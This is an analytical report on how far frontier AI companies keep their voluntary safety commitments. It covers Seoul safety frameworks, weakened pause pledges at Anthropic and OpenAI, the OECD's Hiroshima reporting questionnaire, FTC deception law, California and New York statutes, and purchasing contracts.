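|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of dangerous capability | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing designed to reveal a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |

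Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had the first three elements, the ones closest to the central Seoul promise. About a third of the signatories had therefore kept that promise on paper by the end of 2025. The match is approximate because METR looked for capability thresholds, while the Seoul text refers to risk thresholds. A company like Naver might say its document meets the text in its own way.

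Even frameworks with the same elements differ substantially. A model reaches OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives meaningful help to a novice creating a known threat. Meta defines its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model could fall below them if another tool offers the same help. Cohere's framework mostly covers harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and barely addresses the severe risks discussed at Seoul.

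### Promises to stop

The Future of Life Institute found by mid-2026 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, four of the six companies with a complete set, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. It did not assess the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the seven experts who graded the companies share the institute's concerns about AI risk. Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalises companies that release their weights openly. Both are fair reasons to be cautious about the grades, which reflect the panel's judgment. The finding about pause pledges is easier to confirm because the companies' documents are public.

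The clearest case is Anthropic, which wrote the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Its original policy required the company to pause training if its safety procedures fell behind its models. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a plan for reducing risks and to have outsiders without major conflicts of interest review its risk reports.

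Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saying that unilateral commitments are futile "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could equally have made it in 2023, when it made the promise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but thinks that it broke promises people had relied on and that this will make it harder for developers and governments to trust each other's commitments.

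Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This was more cautious than its policy had required since February. But a pause on release is narrower than a pause on training, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

OpenAI's record is also mixed. Its framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "critical" level. In August 2026 the company judged that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks. It stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules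 after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had crossed the threshold. The framework appears to have helped cause the training pauses and the new monitoring, which were expensive.

At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching thresholds that largely dated from 2023. It said the new safeguards would be tougher, and they may be. But a company that can move a threshold when a model gets close to it decides how much the threshold constrains it. Outsiders also struggle to tell who applies the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. It also cites the company's reply that the team still exists.

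### The OECD's questionnaire

Of the three early texts, only the Hiroshima code got an official monitoring scheme. The G7 asked the OECD to develop it, and 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft in the summer of 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*.

The first version had 39 questions in seven groups. They covered how an organisation identifies risks, how it manages them and protects information, what it publishes about its systems, who is responsible for incidents, how it labels AI content, what safety research it supports, and how its work benefits society. Organisations answered in their own words, and the OECD published the answers in full. A second version, launched in May 2026, added questions on AI agents and tick-boxes to make answers easier to compare.

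Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, nobody verifies the answers. Staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for giving inaccurate information or acting inconsistently with its report, but it would have to learn of this from somebody else.

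Bogen and colleagues reviewed the first 24 reports, surveyed 110 people and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most were general, and many did not distinguish between what a company was doing and what it planned to do. Companies described their red teaming but rarely gave results. These weaknesses came partly from the questions, many of which covered whether an organisation did something but not how. Some large developers mostly linked to documents they had already published, which they could later change without anyone noticing.

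OECD records show 25 reports in 2025 and 35 in 2026 up to November 19. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Amazon reported in 2025, and Cohere in 2026. Google was among the first group to report and seems to have reported again. Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers have not reported. Mistral had promised to, as one of more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use the new version (OECD, 2026). Amazon made the same pledge but had not filed a second report by November 19, although the rules call for one every 12 months.

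Many of the 60 reports on the Hiroshima code come from organisations that have little to do with frontier AI, including the Paris transport operator RATP, several small consultancies and a preparatory school in South Korea. The OECD wanted broad participation, and a small firm may well learn something by filling in the form. But perhaps only a dozen of the reports are useful for checking whether frontier developers follow the code, and in those the companies are describing themselves.

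The scheme still has some value because journalists and regulators can compare a written answer with later events, and a false answer could have legal consequences.

### Deception law

Those consequences would most likely come from consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which no law had required them to write in that form. In 2011 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had misled users about privacy. It paid $5 billion after the FTC decided that it had violated the resulting order.

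A deception case requires a promise specific enough to be false. The FTC has a fairly simple case if a developer states that outside experts test every major model before release and then releases one without that testing, but probably has no case if the developer only said it would consult experts where appropriate. The FTC must also show that the statement mattered to consumers, and someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have heard of its maker's threshold for biological weapons. A company that openly withdraws a promise, as Anthropic did, is also harder to accuse of deception than one that quietly ignores it.

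CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. The investigation doesn't establish that anyone was deceived, but it has already given the FTC access to evidence that a voluntary scheme could not require companies to provide.

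The FTC decides whom to investigate and when to settle, so the strength of this route depends on the agency's leadership. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps oversee the White House Accord. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. Companies can also reduce their legal exposure by promising less.

### Statutes in California and New York

A legislature can also turn a voluntary practice into a duty. METR proposed frontier safety frameworks in 2023, developers adopted them voluntarily, and in September 2025 California enacted a law requiring them. Under Senate Bill 53, in a passage quoted by METR, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. It has applied since January 1, 2026, and the state's attorney general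 can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The Trump administration has tried to limit states' power to regulate AI, and Congress could override both laws.

The words "comply with" are the important addition, because a company that ignores its framework now risks a lawsuit in California, whether or not it signed anything at Seoul. Under the Seoul text, it risked only criticism. The developer still writes the framework and chooses its thresholds, and may change them if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic replaced its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect. There is no sign that the law caused this, and the company gave other reasons. Still, because the law enforces whatever a company writes, the company's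 lawyers have a reason to remove its firmest commitments.

The law seems to have had more effect on publication. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had voluntary frameworks before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI had them by March 2025.

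Legislators, and then prosecutors, control this route. Developers influence it earlier, because legislators in a hurry tend to copy existing practices.

### Purchasing and contracts

Customers can make keeping a commitment a condition of purchase, as governments did with private security companies. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large corporate users consider companies' reports to the OECD when choosing suppliers. This would take little effort, and a developer that didn't complete the OECD questionnaire would risk losing sales.

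A military customer with enough buying power to enforce a safety commitment can also use that power to demand exceptions to it. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax rules that prohibited the use of its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous killing.

The parties to a contract can enforce it. The Bangladesh Accord worked in part because unions had signed it and could take brands to arbitration. Frontier AI has few agreements of that kind. OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute that gave it access to their models for testing, and Wang and colleagues treat these as the only good evidence of information sharing with the government. Neither memorandum gives the public the right to enforce it.

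The companies that signed the White House Accord must hire auditors by the end of December. Each contract will be between a developer and an auditor it pays. If the developer restricts the audit, the auditor might complain about access or fees, but has little reason to sue on everyone else's behalf. A large customer, such as a hospital group, would have a better reason to sue. It could write the developer's safety framework into its licence, with a right to cancel if the developer departed from it. That would help mainly with harms the customer cares about, such as unreliable or insecure products, and much less with a catastrophe that affects strangers.

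### Whether companies keep promises they drafted

The seven companies that joined the White House commitments in July 2023, and could comment on the wording, scored an average of 69% for keeping them. The eight that accepted the finished text in September averaged 45%. This may be evidence that companies keep commitments better when they have a say in the wording. Both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence, so the first group's head start is unlikely to explain the gap.

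Size and type of business explain the difference in scores at least as well as taking part in the talks does. Six of the first seven companies are among the largest or best-funded developers in the world, with staff to run safety programmes and write about them. The seventh, Inflection, took part in the same talks but was much smaller, and it scored 37%, level with the weakest companies in the September group. The six high scorers were also all members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on meeting commitments like these. Officials probably drafted the text, so the comparison is between companies that were consulted and companies that were not.

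By contrast, Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped shape the OECD scheme's questionnaire had answered it. Some of the others may not have been AI companies with anything to report.

Safety frameworks are the purest case of company drafting, since each developer wrote its own in full. Most of the companies published theirs, and OpenAI acted on one of its thresholds despite the considerable burden of doing so. But four leading developers weakened the clause that would have been most burdensome to keep. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar record. They prevented accidents at their own plants but cut pollution more slowly than other companies. Having written a promise itself doesn't seem to stop a company from weakening it when keeping it would mean falling behind a rival.

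There are too few cases to support a stronger conclusion. Only the White House and Seoul commitments have produced compliance data across many companies, and nobody has established who drafted either. The first deadlines under the White House Accord, which a company drafted, are still weeks away. The New Delhi data is due in 2027. The EU code has independent authors, but it is also backed by a law, which regulators have only been able to enforce since August.

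Some promises are also harder to keep than others. Publishing a document costs little, while stopping a training run could cost billions, so a simple count of promises kept would favour whichever drafter asked for less. The political climate and the strength of competition also changed between 2023 and 2026. Most of the evidence comes from what companies chose to publish.

A better comparison may be possible by the end of 2027. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all accepted both the Accord and the safety chapter of the EU code, and both texts provide for outside assessment. Researchers could compare how much access each company gave its assessors under each text, and what the assessors were free to report. The companies would be the same in both cases, although the EU could fine them for breaking its rules and the White House could not.
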